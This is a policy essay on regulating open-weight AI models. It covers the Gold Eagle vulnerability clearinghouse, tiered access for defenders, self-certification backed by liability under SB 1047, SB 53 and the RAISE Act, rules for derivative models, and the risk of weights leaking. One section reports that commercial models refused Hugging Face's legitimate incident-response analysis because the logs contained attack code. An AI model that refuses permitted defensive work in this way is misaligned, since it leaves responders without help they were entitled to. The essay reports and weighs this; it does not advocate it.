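The US government has begun to organise the repair work. Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary review window, also ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War run it, and companies collaborate voluntarily (National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*).

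By August, Gold Eagle could take in reports, check them and remove duplicates before passing them to the government's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This should help with duplicates like the 1,600 or more that VulnCheck counted among Anthropic's findings. If ten companies used the same unreleased model to scan the same open-source library, the maintainer could receive one checked report instead of ten.

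But Gold Eagle does not order companies to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026), and sorting reports does not give volunteers more time to write patches. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Commey notes that the White House announcement gave no figures for repair times or harm prevented, so nobody can yet say how much Gold Eagle raises μ.

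### When the defender's tools refuse

Defenders who have access to a model may still find that it refuses to do the work they need. This happened to Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the case that the five senators cited in their letter. To reconstruct the attack, its security team first sent more than 17,000 recorded events to leading commercial models through their APIs. According to Hugging Face's account, which Commey summarises, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team finished the analysis with the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept passwords and other sensitive evidence away from outside companies.

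The episode is a good argument for letting incident responders keep a capable open-weight model ready, but it doesn't show that publishing more weights makes everyone safer. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models or run a controlled comparison, and there is no record of how long the providers would have taken to lift the restrictions. The company recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model of one's own as a fallback.

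A required delay could hinder responders in such an emergency. If GLM 5.2 had still been awaiting release, Hugging Face would have needed another model or special access. A law could reduce this problem by letting responders obtain the delayed weights under contract for a particular incident. Commey proposes something similar for critical infrastructure, where the operator would vet a self-hosted model in advance without anyone needing to publish it.

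In Anthropic's newer access programme, how much defenders can do with the model depends on their level of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each operation per access level. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the basic level for defenders, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the level for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Many of the blocks at the basic level were probably intended, since the exercises measure skill at carrying out attacks. But the models Hugging Face tried also treated its records as an attack. In a staged release, defenders would therefore need the same less restricted version as the vetted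 testers, with close monitoring.

### Who counts as a defender?

Anthropic chose its first partners mostly for the importance of their software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the importance of their software is sensible when so few can have access. A browser maker can protect hundreds of millions of people with one automatic update, so a small hospital gains more from that update than from its own copy of the model.

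The rule leaves out organisations that write software for themselves, and small suppliers whose products nobody has listed as critical. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best cyber tools. Giving early access to even 200 partners reaches only a tiny fraction of them.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels. Small security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the basic level, and Anthropic aims to answer within a few days. The second level allows users to test attacks, but it is open only to organisations and a review may take a few weeks. The highest level, for systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, goes to a small group that Anthropic vets with the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding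 the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the aim is to let security teams choose the access that suits their work.

A gifted student without a record of reported flaws could still find it hard to qualify, and a foreign power company may dislike needing Washington's approval to test its own grid. If a law gave defenders 30 days of early access and vetting took three weeks of that, they would have nine days left to find and fix flaws. An agency could avoid this delay by approving defenders once, in advance, for every model with an early-access period. It should also pay for patches to widely used open-source software, because the maintainers may get access but have no paid staff to act on the findings.

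### Does this carry over to biology?

Commey's evidence comes from cybersecurity, and he leaves its relevance to other fields open. In cybersecurity, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and patch it before an attacker exploits it. Biology offers few such repairs. If a model helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous, protection may require a new vaccine, better ventilation or wider testing for disease. These take months or years and depend on factories, clinical trials and public budgets.

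If a new biological defence took two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries were as slow as in Commey's basic case, a 21-day window would succeed about 3% of the time and a 90-day window about 10%. Sharing the model's findings with many defenders could also spread the dangerous knowledge that the window was meant to restrict.

Some biological defences are closer to software in how quickly they can be updated. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences, and they could use early access to test whether a model helps customers disguise them. They might be able to update their screening within weeks, although this wouldn't cover laboratories that make their own DNA or suppliers that don't screen. For most other biological dangers, a few weeks of early access would help more with deciding whether to publish the weights than with preparing for their release.

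## Could self-certification backed by liability replace prior review?

Self-certification makes release lawful as soon as the developer signs, while outside testing, government review and early access for defenders all depend on other people finishing their work before a deadline.

The standard would have to set requirements that an auditor can check afterwards. For example, it might require that the model score below a stated threshold in cybersecurity and biology after a stated number of weeks of adversarial fine-tuning. A senior officer would sign a statement before release that the model met the standard. The statement could include a digital fingerprint of the weight file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that a developer couldn't test one version and publish another. The developer would keep its test records for some years, and auditors would check a sample of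 releases. A false statement would bring a fine even if nobody had been hurt. Victims or the state could also sue if the model caused harm.

California's SB 1047 had most of these parts. The two state laws that followed it have fewer.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care in implementing safeguards. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable.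 No official had to approve the model, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance no more than 30 days after the first release. The attorney general might therefore not learn of a poor assessment of an open-weight model until a month after the weights were public.

The bill made some allowance for open weights by requiring a developer to be able to shut down only the copies of its model that it controlled. In other ways, publishing the weights increased the developer's burden. Its safety plan had to explain how it tested for later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and its duty of care extended to altered copies. It could not use its licence terms to pass its liability to the people who downloaded the model. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September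 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

A year later, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, left out the general duty of care and the ban on releases with unreasonable risk. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report before or when it deploys the model. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and outsiders' role in them. Deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing weights counts. But the duty applies only to new or substantially modified models, so a company that publishes the weights of a model it already hosts could argue that it owes no second report.

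SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. They can change a framework and take 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons, so a developer could weaken its tests, release the weights and explain the change afterwards. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation without proving harm, but only from large developers. A smaller company that trains a covered model must publish the short report, but the act sets no fine for failing to publish it.

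New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same report at release as SB 53 and defines deployment in the same way. It also forbids a large developer to deploy a model in New York without a current filing at the Department of Financial Services. The filing covers owners, addresses and contacts but contains no safety evidence,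 and nobody has to approve the model.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty at release | Assess the model, record the tests, take reasonable care | Publish a report, with risk assessments if the developer is large | The same report; large developers also need a current filing |
| Officer's signature | Within 30 days after release | Not required | Not required |
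| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Must the state show harm? | Harm or an imminent threat | No | No |

All three use the threshold of 10^26 operations, so none would have covered gpt-oss or Llama 3.1 405B. Congress could also override the two that passed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the House discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws on model development, and that these two were among the laws most exposed.

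### When liability works better than prior rules

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or prior regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault can pay, whether it would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

Liability often has an advantage over prior review because a developer knows its own data and training methods better than an official does and, under the threat of a lawsuit, can choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk. With open weights, though, the developer may not know what the model can do after someone else has trained it further. A government tester with classified knowledge of weapons may also understand the danger better than the developer does.

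Liability is also usually cheaper to administer. Shavell (2012) points out that officials check compliance with a regulation whether or not anything goes wrong, while a court examines a defendant's care only after harm, so it can examine each case more closely. But when disasters are rare, courts never examine most careless developers. If a careless release has a 2% chance of causing harm, about 98 of every 100 careless developers will never have to defend their conduct in court.

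For the most dangerous open-weight models, developers may be unable to pay for the harm or may never be sued, and both possibilities favour rules that apply before release. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better alone and that using both generally works best.

### When the developer can't pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyses defendants whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. Let x be the cost of precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident and L the harm. Society does best if the developer minimises x + p(x)L. A developer that cares only about its average outcome and can lose no more than its assets, y, will minimise x + p(x)y.

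Suppose a $20 million precaution, such as filtering dangerous texts out of the training data, cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $200 million to $100 million, so society gains $100 million for $20 million. But a firm that can lose at most $500 million cuts its own expected loss only from $10 million to $5 million. It would spend $20 million to save $5 million, so it does not take the precaution.

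That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm its model causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so the precaution removes its whole expected loss instead of half. The next table shows what the precaution saves the firm under each rule, if victims always sue and always win when the firm is liable.

| Assets at stake | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the firm spend $20 million? |
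|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | $30 million | Only under negligence |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $60 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Yes |

A negligence rule lowers the assets needed from $2 billion to $1 billion. It also suits open weights better because their developers collect only a small part of the benefit. A model might be worth $300 million to its users but earn its developer only $30 million. If a $20 million precaution leaves $100 million in expected harm, society gains $180 million from the release. Under strict liability, a rich developer would face $120 million in costs against $30 million in income, and would not release the weights. Under negligence, it would pay only for the precaution and would release them.

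A large company can also shield its assets from damages claims by publishing the weights through a subsidiary with few assets. SB 1047 would have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. This would help when the parent company is rich, but a small independent developer has no parent to pay the damages.

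### Insurance, minimum assets and fines

If the firm had to insure the full $10 billion under strict liability, a fair premium would be $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. The firm would spend $20 million on the precaution to save $100 million. Even $2.5 billion of cover would change its decision, because the precaution would cut the premium by $25 million. But few developers could afford the full premium, and an insurer would struggle to set one for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

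The insurer must also be able to see what the firm does. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads a firm to take the right level of care if its premium depends on that care. Otherwise the firm takes no care, because it pays the same premium either way and has nothing of its own at risk. An insurer can check records of data filtering fairly easily. It is harder to tell whether the people running a hostile fine-tuning test really tried, so insurers might insist on an independent tester.

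A minimum-asset rule would keep out firms that can't pay for the harm they might do. Shavell objects that it would exclude too many firms. In his example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but the expected damage is only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. If the law required assets of $2 million, an owner willing to pay the $100,000 might still have to stay out. In the open-weight example, a rule that ensured the developer took the precaution under strict liability would require $2 billion in assets, far more than a university laboratory or a new company could show.

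A fine for a false statement is more practical because a legislature can base it on the cost of the precaution rather than the size of the disaster. The $500 million firm would need to face another $15 million in expected penalties to have a reason to take the precaution. If it had to certify that it took the precaution, and audits caught half of all false statements, a $30 million fine would be enough. If audits caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be $150 million, which the firm could still pay.

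The state laws fall far short of this. The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, so a firm would save money by skipping the precaution even if it were certain to be caught. Prosecutors might count several violations, but they would need at least 15 to cancel out that saving. SB 1047's fine would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, since the fear of prison can influence people who have little money to lose, although imprisonment is costly for society. SB 1047 required an officer's signature but listed no personal penalty for the officer.

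Fines of this kind could let self-certification replace prior review where the developer is certifying that it took a specific step, such as running a six-week test on the published weights. But a developer could run the test properly, miss a dangerous capability and still sign a true statement. Prior review might catch that mistake, whereas an audit after release would come too late. For models well below the open-weight frontier, that risk is small enough to accept. For a model that has new capabilities or scores close to the limit on the developer's own test, self-certification should open a review window rather than replace prior review.

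### Altered weights and missing defendants

Liability for harm becomes much less certain once strangers can change the model. Suppose a company publishes weights, a hobbyist removes the model's refusals, and a criminal trains that version on stolen hacking tools and uses it to shut down a water utility. The utility would have to show which model the criminal used. The company could then argue that its weights made little difference, because the criminal could have used another model. It could also blame the hobbyist and the criminal, and a court may accept that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between the release and the harm, unless the company should have foreseen the crime.

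SB 1047 addressed part of this argument. Its definition of critical harm included harm that an altered copy of a model caused or materially enabled, and it required developers to take reasonable care to make such harm traceable to the model. The definition excluded harm if the developer's creation or release of the model did not materially contribute to it. The RAISE Act does not resolve the argument. It preserves a large developer's right to claim that another person, entity or factor may be responsible, and it creates no right for victims to sue.

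These doubts weaken the incentive further. If the utility had a one-in-four chance of winning, the precaution would save the $500 million firm $1.25 million under strict liability, down from $5 million. Under negligence, the precaution would pay for itself only if a firm had at least $4 billion at stake.

If a developer fine-tunes its model as an attacker would and the model becomes dangerous, the result is good evidence in court that the developer foresaw the danger. A developer worried only about lawsuits might therefore prefer not to run the test. Self-certification corrects this if the standard requires the test, because a developer that skipped it would be signing a false statement. To show that the statement was false, the state would only have to compare it with the developer's records, rather than trace an attack through changes other people made to the model.

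The laws also differ on which harms count as added by the developer. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. A rival's model below the threshold for covered models was such a source, so a large developer could have cited it to argue that the exclusion applied. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, like the FRONTIER Act, prevent this by not counting other foundation models as sources.

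Some developers would never face an American court. The RAISE Act applies to any covered model that operates even partly in New York, which as written includes a Chinese model running on a computer in Buffalo. But a New York judgment would be hard to enforce against a company with no assets or staff in the United States. The state could instead make American hosting companies liable, since they have money and can stop offering a model. Shavell notes that extending liability to another party reduces risk only to the extent that this party can control the one causing harm. A hosting company has no say in how a Beijing laboratory tests its models, and if it stops offering one, users can still download the weights elsewhere.

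### The White House accord

Six companies accepted a looser form of self-certification on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a single page with four commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor will also assess the controls, and an independent board committee will receive the reports. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

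On 3 December, administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. According to CNA, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they will implement the controls. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then.

The auditors will therefore start work before the companies are required to have minimum standards for them to check. The accord also sets no penalty, though a signatory that made a materially false claim about how it manages catastrophic risk might break California's SB 53 and face a small fine. The signatories could afford much larger fines. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral, which released three of the most prominent open-weight models of recent years, did not sign.

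### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed using a reward instead of a penalty, by giving companies antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open-weight releases. Leading developers have already asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models.

Antitrust protection has become more valuable since the accord, because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and, as Crowell & Moring reports, plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The threat of losing the protection could influence a company regardless of its assets, and nobody would have to prove that a particular model had caused harm. But the protection appeals only to companies that want to cooperate with their competitors. A university or a Chinese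 developer would gain little from it and could keep releasing models.

The aim also differs from that of a waiting period. The institute wants more American open-weight releases, because Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It accepts that only a narrow range of models may be strong enough to compete with the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. As Chinese models improve, American models will need to be more capable to compete, and it will become harder to show that their weights are safe to release.

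A promised release date would give a company one more reason to want a lenient evaluator, so the company shouldn't choose who evaluates its model. If the model fails, the company should be able to miss the date without losing its antitrust protection.

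## How should the rules treat fine-tuned versions, merges and small releasers?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can change them and publish the result. Testers would be unable to keep up if a release mandate covered every modified version, but exempting them all would make the mandate easy to evade.

### What it takes to make a derivative

People who fine-tune a model often save computing power by training only an adapter, a small add-on file that modifies the original weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same structure, for instance by averaging them. Compression, usually called quantization, stores each weight less precisely. The 405 billion weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, and about 200 at four bits. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on another's answers.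 Distillation produced the version of DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer.

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Meta trained the 405-billion-weight model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The table applies the same arithmetic to derivatives of that model, using illustrative amounts of text.

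| Derivative | Operations | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred books | 2.4 × 10^19 | Less than a millionth |
| Average with another model of the same size | About 10^12 | Practically none |
| Compress by rounding every weight | About 10^12 | Practically none |
| Distil into an eight-billion-weight model, using a billion tokens of answers | 8.6 × 10^20 | About one part in 44,000 |

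The fine-tune would take about seven hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip at full speed, although a model this large needs several chips just to fit in memory. Some methods of merging and compression use more compute than the table shows, because they involve testing many mixtures or running sample text through the model.

Compression adds no new skills, but it lets people with cheaper hardware run the model. Fine-tuning can add skills or quickly restore ones that the developer tried to remove by unlearning.

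### How many there are, and who publishes them

Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site passed 2 million public models in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 of them in its August report, against 82,506 for Google's models, as quoted by Constellation Research (2026). Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The total depends on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face found 113,000 for Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

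People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about 70,000 a year. If each one took a testing team six weeks, as in the earlier staffing example, testing this one family would occupy nearly 9,000 teams.

Many publishers are individuals or small groups. Independent developers accounted for 39% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. They often repackage other people's work. The *Darwin Family* (2026) models, merged without any training, had about 96,000 downloads by April 2026, roughly two-thirds of them for compressed copies that other people had made. Across Hugging Face, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models trained further on large amounts of general text, and 4% to compressed models.

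Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models and found one small IBM model with 146 descendants over five generations. Merges were much rarer than other derivatives. In about 15% of cases the new model had a different licence from its parent, usually a looser one, and sometimes the change appeared to break the parent's terms. A derivative's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's. Lawmakers therefore can't rely on licence terms to pass safety duties on to the publishers of derivatives, or on a model's page to explain what its publisher changed.

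### Where existing rules draw the line

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier draft set the limit at a quarter of the original model's computation. An intermediate version, which a California Assembly committee analysed, had the fixed number of operations but no minimum cost.

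The final bill was meant to keep the original developer responsible for smaller changes by classing the results as "covered model derivatives". But its clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those that used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the clause excluded fine-tunes that cost $10 million or less, which are almost all of them. A court might not have read it literally, because the bill separately required the original developer to account for fine-tuning by others in its testing.

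The FRONTIER Act covers models based on the computation used to train them, but its heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. The U.S. House text counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. A lightly altered copy of a frontier model could therefore be a frontier model too, although it is unclear whether someone who did only the fine-tuning "trained" it. A developer must write a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The June discussion draft also exempted anyone with revenue below $50 million from its basic duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but the July bill dropped that exemption.

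Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods produced equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The EU's AI Act sets no threshold for modified models, so the European Commission (2025) proposed one in its guidelines. A person who modifies a model becomes its "provider", with duties of their own, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that is about 6.7 × 10^25. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model has systemic risk, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. People who modify the model in this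 example could therefore face a limit twenty times lower if its developer keeps the computation secret.

The European Commission admits that few modifications now reach a third of the original model's training compute. Its *General FAQ* describes this limit as deliberately high, so that most people who adapt models have no new obligations. But the guidelines are not binding, and each case still needs its own assessment. The Commission could therefore argue that a change with dangerous results was "significant" even if it used little compute, which a hobbyist reading the FAQ would not expect.

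A relative limit can also miss large changes made in small steps. If five people in turn each add training equal to a fifth of the original, the last model has had twice the original training, but none of the five has exceeded the limit. A law could prevent this by requiring modifiers to count all changes since the last evaluation, but they would then need records that many model pages don't contain.

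### Three cases

In the first case, a large American company spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses unlearning to remove a dangerous biological skill, and publishes the weights. A hobbyist then restores the skill with a fine-tune like the one in the table above. In the second, someone averages the weights of two published models, each trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and the result is better at hacking than either. In the third, a public university trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations on a government supercomputer and gives the weights away. The last column shows a rule that applies only to models above a measured level of dangerous capability.

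| | SB 1047 | FRONTIER Act | EU guidelines | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fine-tune | No duty for the hobbyist; the company had to test for such changes | Possibly a frontier model, but the hobbyist is too small for the main duties | Hobbyist is far below a third and not a provider | Covered, if anyone tests it |
| Merge | Not covered, because neither parent is | Not covered, unless officials add the parents' training together | Parents covered; the person merging them adds almost no computation | Covered, if anyone tests it |
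| University model | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed to have systemic risk, so full duties | Covered only if it scores high |

The two American rules do not cover the merge, although it is the only model of the three with a skill that nobody has assessed. The EU rule puts its heaviest duties on the university, whose model might be mediocre. The university could argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it would have to produce the evidence, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided. It might also argue that it was not supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which the AI Act requires for the duties to apply, but giving the model away free would not be enough to prove this.

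A larger university model could also escape some rules for reasons unrelated to its capabilities. SB 1047 defined a developer as a "person" and listed only nongovernmental bodies, so it might not have covered a public university, though it would have covered a private one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would probably be exempt from the framework and audit requirements, because few universities spend $1 billion on AI in three years.

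### Who should have the duty?

The original developer is best placed to test for cheap modifications. It has the weights before anyone else, and one adversarial fine-tuning test can show what thousands of later fine-tunes might do. It also pays for the test only once, while it can still decide not to publish. But it can't test for changes that rely on a modifier's secret data, or test its model combined with one that doesn't exist yet. Developers that are abroad, have closed down, or published before the law took effect may never run the test. An unlimited duty would also deter careful developers, since they would be responsible for strangers' modifications indefinitely.

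Passing the duty to the modifier seems fairer when the modifier adds the danger. This could work for a company that spends millions training someone else's model for hacking, but it would work badly for most people on Hugging Face. A hobbyist can't pay for a serious evaluation, and someone who restores a dangerous skill on purpose can publish under a false name. Interest in an open model also lasts only about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, so a 30-day wait would leave most harmless derivatives out of date soon after they appeared, while malicious modifiers would ignore the wait.

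Regulators could reach far more derivatives through a few hosting platforms. In its comments to NTIA, Hugging Face said that a platform can add warnings, restrict access to approved users, steer people to safer models and remove models that break its rules. It added that people also share weights privately and through torrents, where these controls don't work. The EU guidelines treat whoever uploads a model as its provider, even when another company runs the site.

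If platforms had to guarantee that every upload was safe, they would have to test thousands of new models a day or refuse uploads from unknown people. Platforms would pay for the tests, and small developers would face delays and mistaken removals. A narrower duty would be more reasonable. The rules could require platforms to check that any model above the law's threshold came with the developer's signed certificate, act quickly when an agency reported a dangerous file, and make uploaders name the parent model. Uploaders could lie about the parent, but platforms could often detect that by comparing the weights.

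A capability threshold would match the danger best, because it would cover the hobbyist's fine-tune and the merge and would probably exempt the university. But a model's capability isn't known until someone measures it, and a fine-tune can be dangerous in one narrow field yet look ordinary on a general test. If every modifier had to run a full test to prove that the rule didn't apply, claiming the exemption would be as burdensome as complying with the rule.

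I think the rules should combine a duty on the original developer with a capability threshold for modifiers. Before release, the developer would run an adversarial fine-tuning test with a stated budget of compute, data and time. Changes within that budget would need no new evaluation, because the developer would already have considered them when deciding to release the model. A modifier would have to evaluate its model only if it knew, or a short public test showed, that the model exceeded the worst result in the original report. The merge would therefore need an evaluation, but the hobbyist's fine-tune would not, because the original developer should have found that result before release.

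This would have little effect on a hobbyist who means harm, because the weights are already public by then, whatever the law requires. It would focus most of the effort on the decision to publish them. It would also need a substitute for parent models that have no published test of this kind, such as the Qwen models that Alibaba released soon after gpt-oss. A public institute could test a few widely used Qwen models and publish the results in general terms, which would help far more modifiers than testing derivatives one by one.

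### Small releasers

In the earlier staffing example, which uses invented prices, six weeks' work by eight specialists costs $500,000. That would add 0.5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 10% to the cost of a $5 million university project. For a fine-tune that cost a few hundred dollars, it would be more than a thousand times the cost of the fine-tune itself. A fixed duty therefore favours large companies even when the rule is the same for everyone.

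The EU reduces this burden by exempting providers of some free and open-source models from writing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model and, if the provider is foreign, appointing a European representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk, or if its licence bans commercial use or demands separate terms above a certain number of users. The guidelines allow reasonable security measures such as checking users' identities, so a developer could probably screen downloads without losing the exemption.

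An exemption for small releasers should depend on the model rather than on its owner's income, because a poor laboratory can publish a dangerous model, and a company could arrange for a small partner to publish one on its behalf. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with the second problem by counting affiliates' revenue and spending, but an independent partner would not be an affiliate. Popularity is no better a test, because a criminal needs to download a dangerous model only once to misuse it. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so exempting them would halve the work but leave that risk in place.

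Public money could pay for the testing instead. The June discussion draft would have created federal testbeds and a voluntary testing programme for foundation models. SB 1047 included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies, if the legislature funded it. An agency could use facilities like these to run a short automated test free of charge. If each test used $50 of computing (an invented figure), testing all of the about 70,000 new Qwen derivatives in a year would cost $3.5 million, less than the yearly cost of one team of eight specialists.

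The short test would exempt low-scoring models immediately and send the few high-scoring ones to human testers. The government would cover testing costs for universities and hobbyists. Releasers could run the public part of the test themselves, and the agency would keep some questions secret. The test would still miss narrow skills its questions didn't cover. The agency should therefore offer a full adversarial fine-tuning test for a university's own large model, which has no tested parent, even if its short-test score looks harmless.

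## What do leaks and foreign releases do to a required delay?

A waiting period, staged release or review window protects people only while outsiders can't get the model's weights or those of an equally capable model. A leak or a foreign developer's release of a similar model can end that protection before the required delay is over.

### Two leaks

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who agreed not to use them commercially. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

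Meta asked sites to remove the copies. One notice called a copy unauthorised distribution and copyright infringement, and the GitHub page it targeted went offline, Vice reported. Such notices could do little about the torrents. Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", according to Boughedda, but it didn't name anyone.

In January 2024, a model called "miqu" appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that in users' first tests it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most respects, and that it came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. According to VentureBeat, he described it as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. He did not name the employee or the customer.

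A developer may have a claim against whoever broke its licence or contract, but damages from a student or a junior employee would rarely cover a serious harm. These two leaks mattered less over time. Withers notes that the effect of any set of weights fades as developers publish better ones, and Meta itself published Llama 2 in July 2023. But a 90-day wait is meant to protect people while a leaked model is still new.

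### How the risk grows

In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch explains that Mistral licenses its weights to customers so that their engineers can modify them. Each customer that holds the weights is another possible source of a leak.

If each of n recipients has the same small, independent risk k of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak in T years is

P(leak) = 1 − e^(−nkT)

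Suppose that k is 1%, an illustrative figure. With 50 recipients and a 30-day wait, nkT is 50 × 0.01 × 30/365, or about 0.041, and the chance of a leak is about 4%. With a 90-day wait, the chance is about 12%.

| Holders of the weights | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| 200 | 15% | 39% | 63% |

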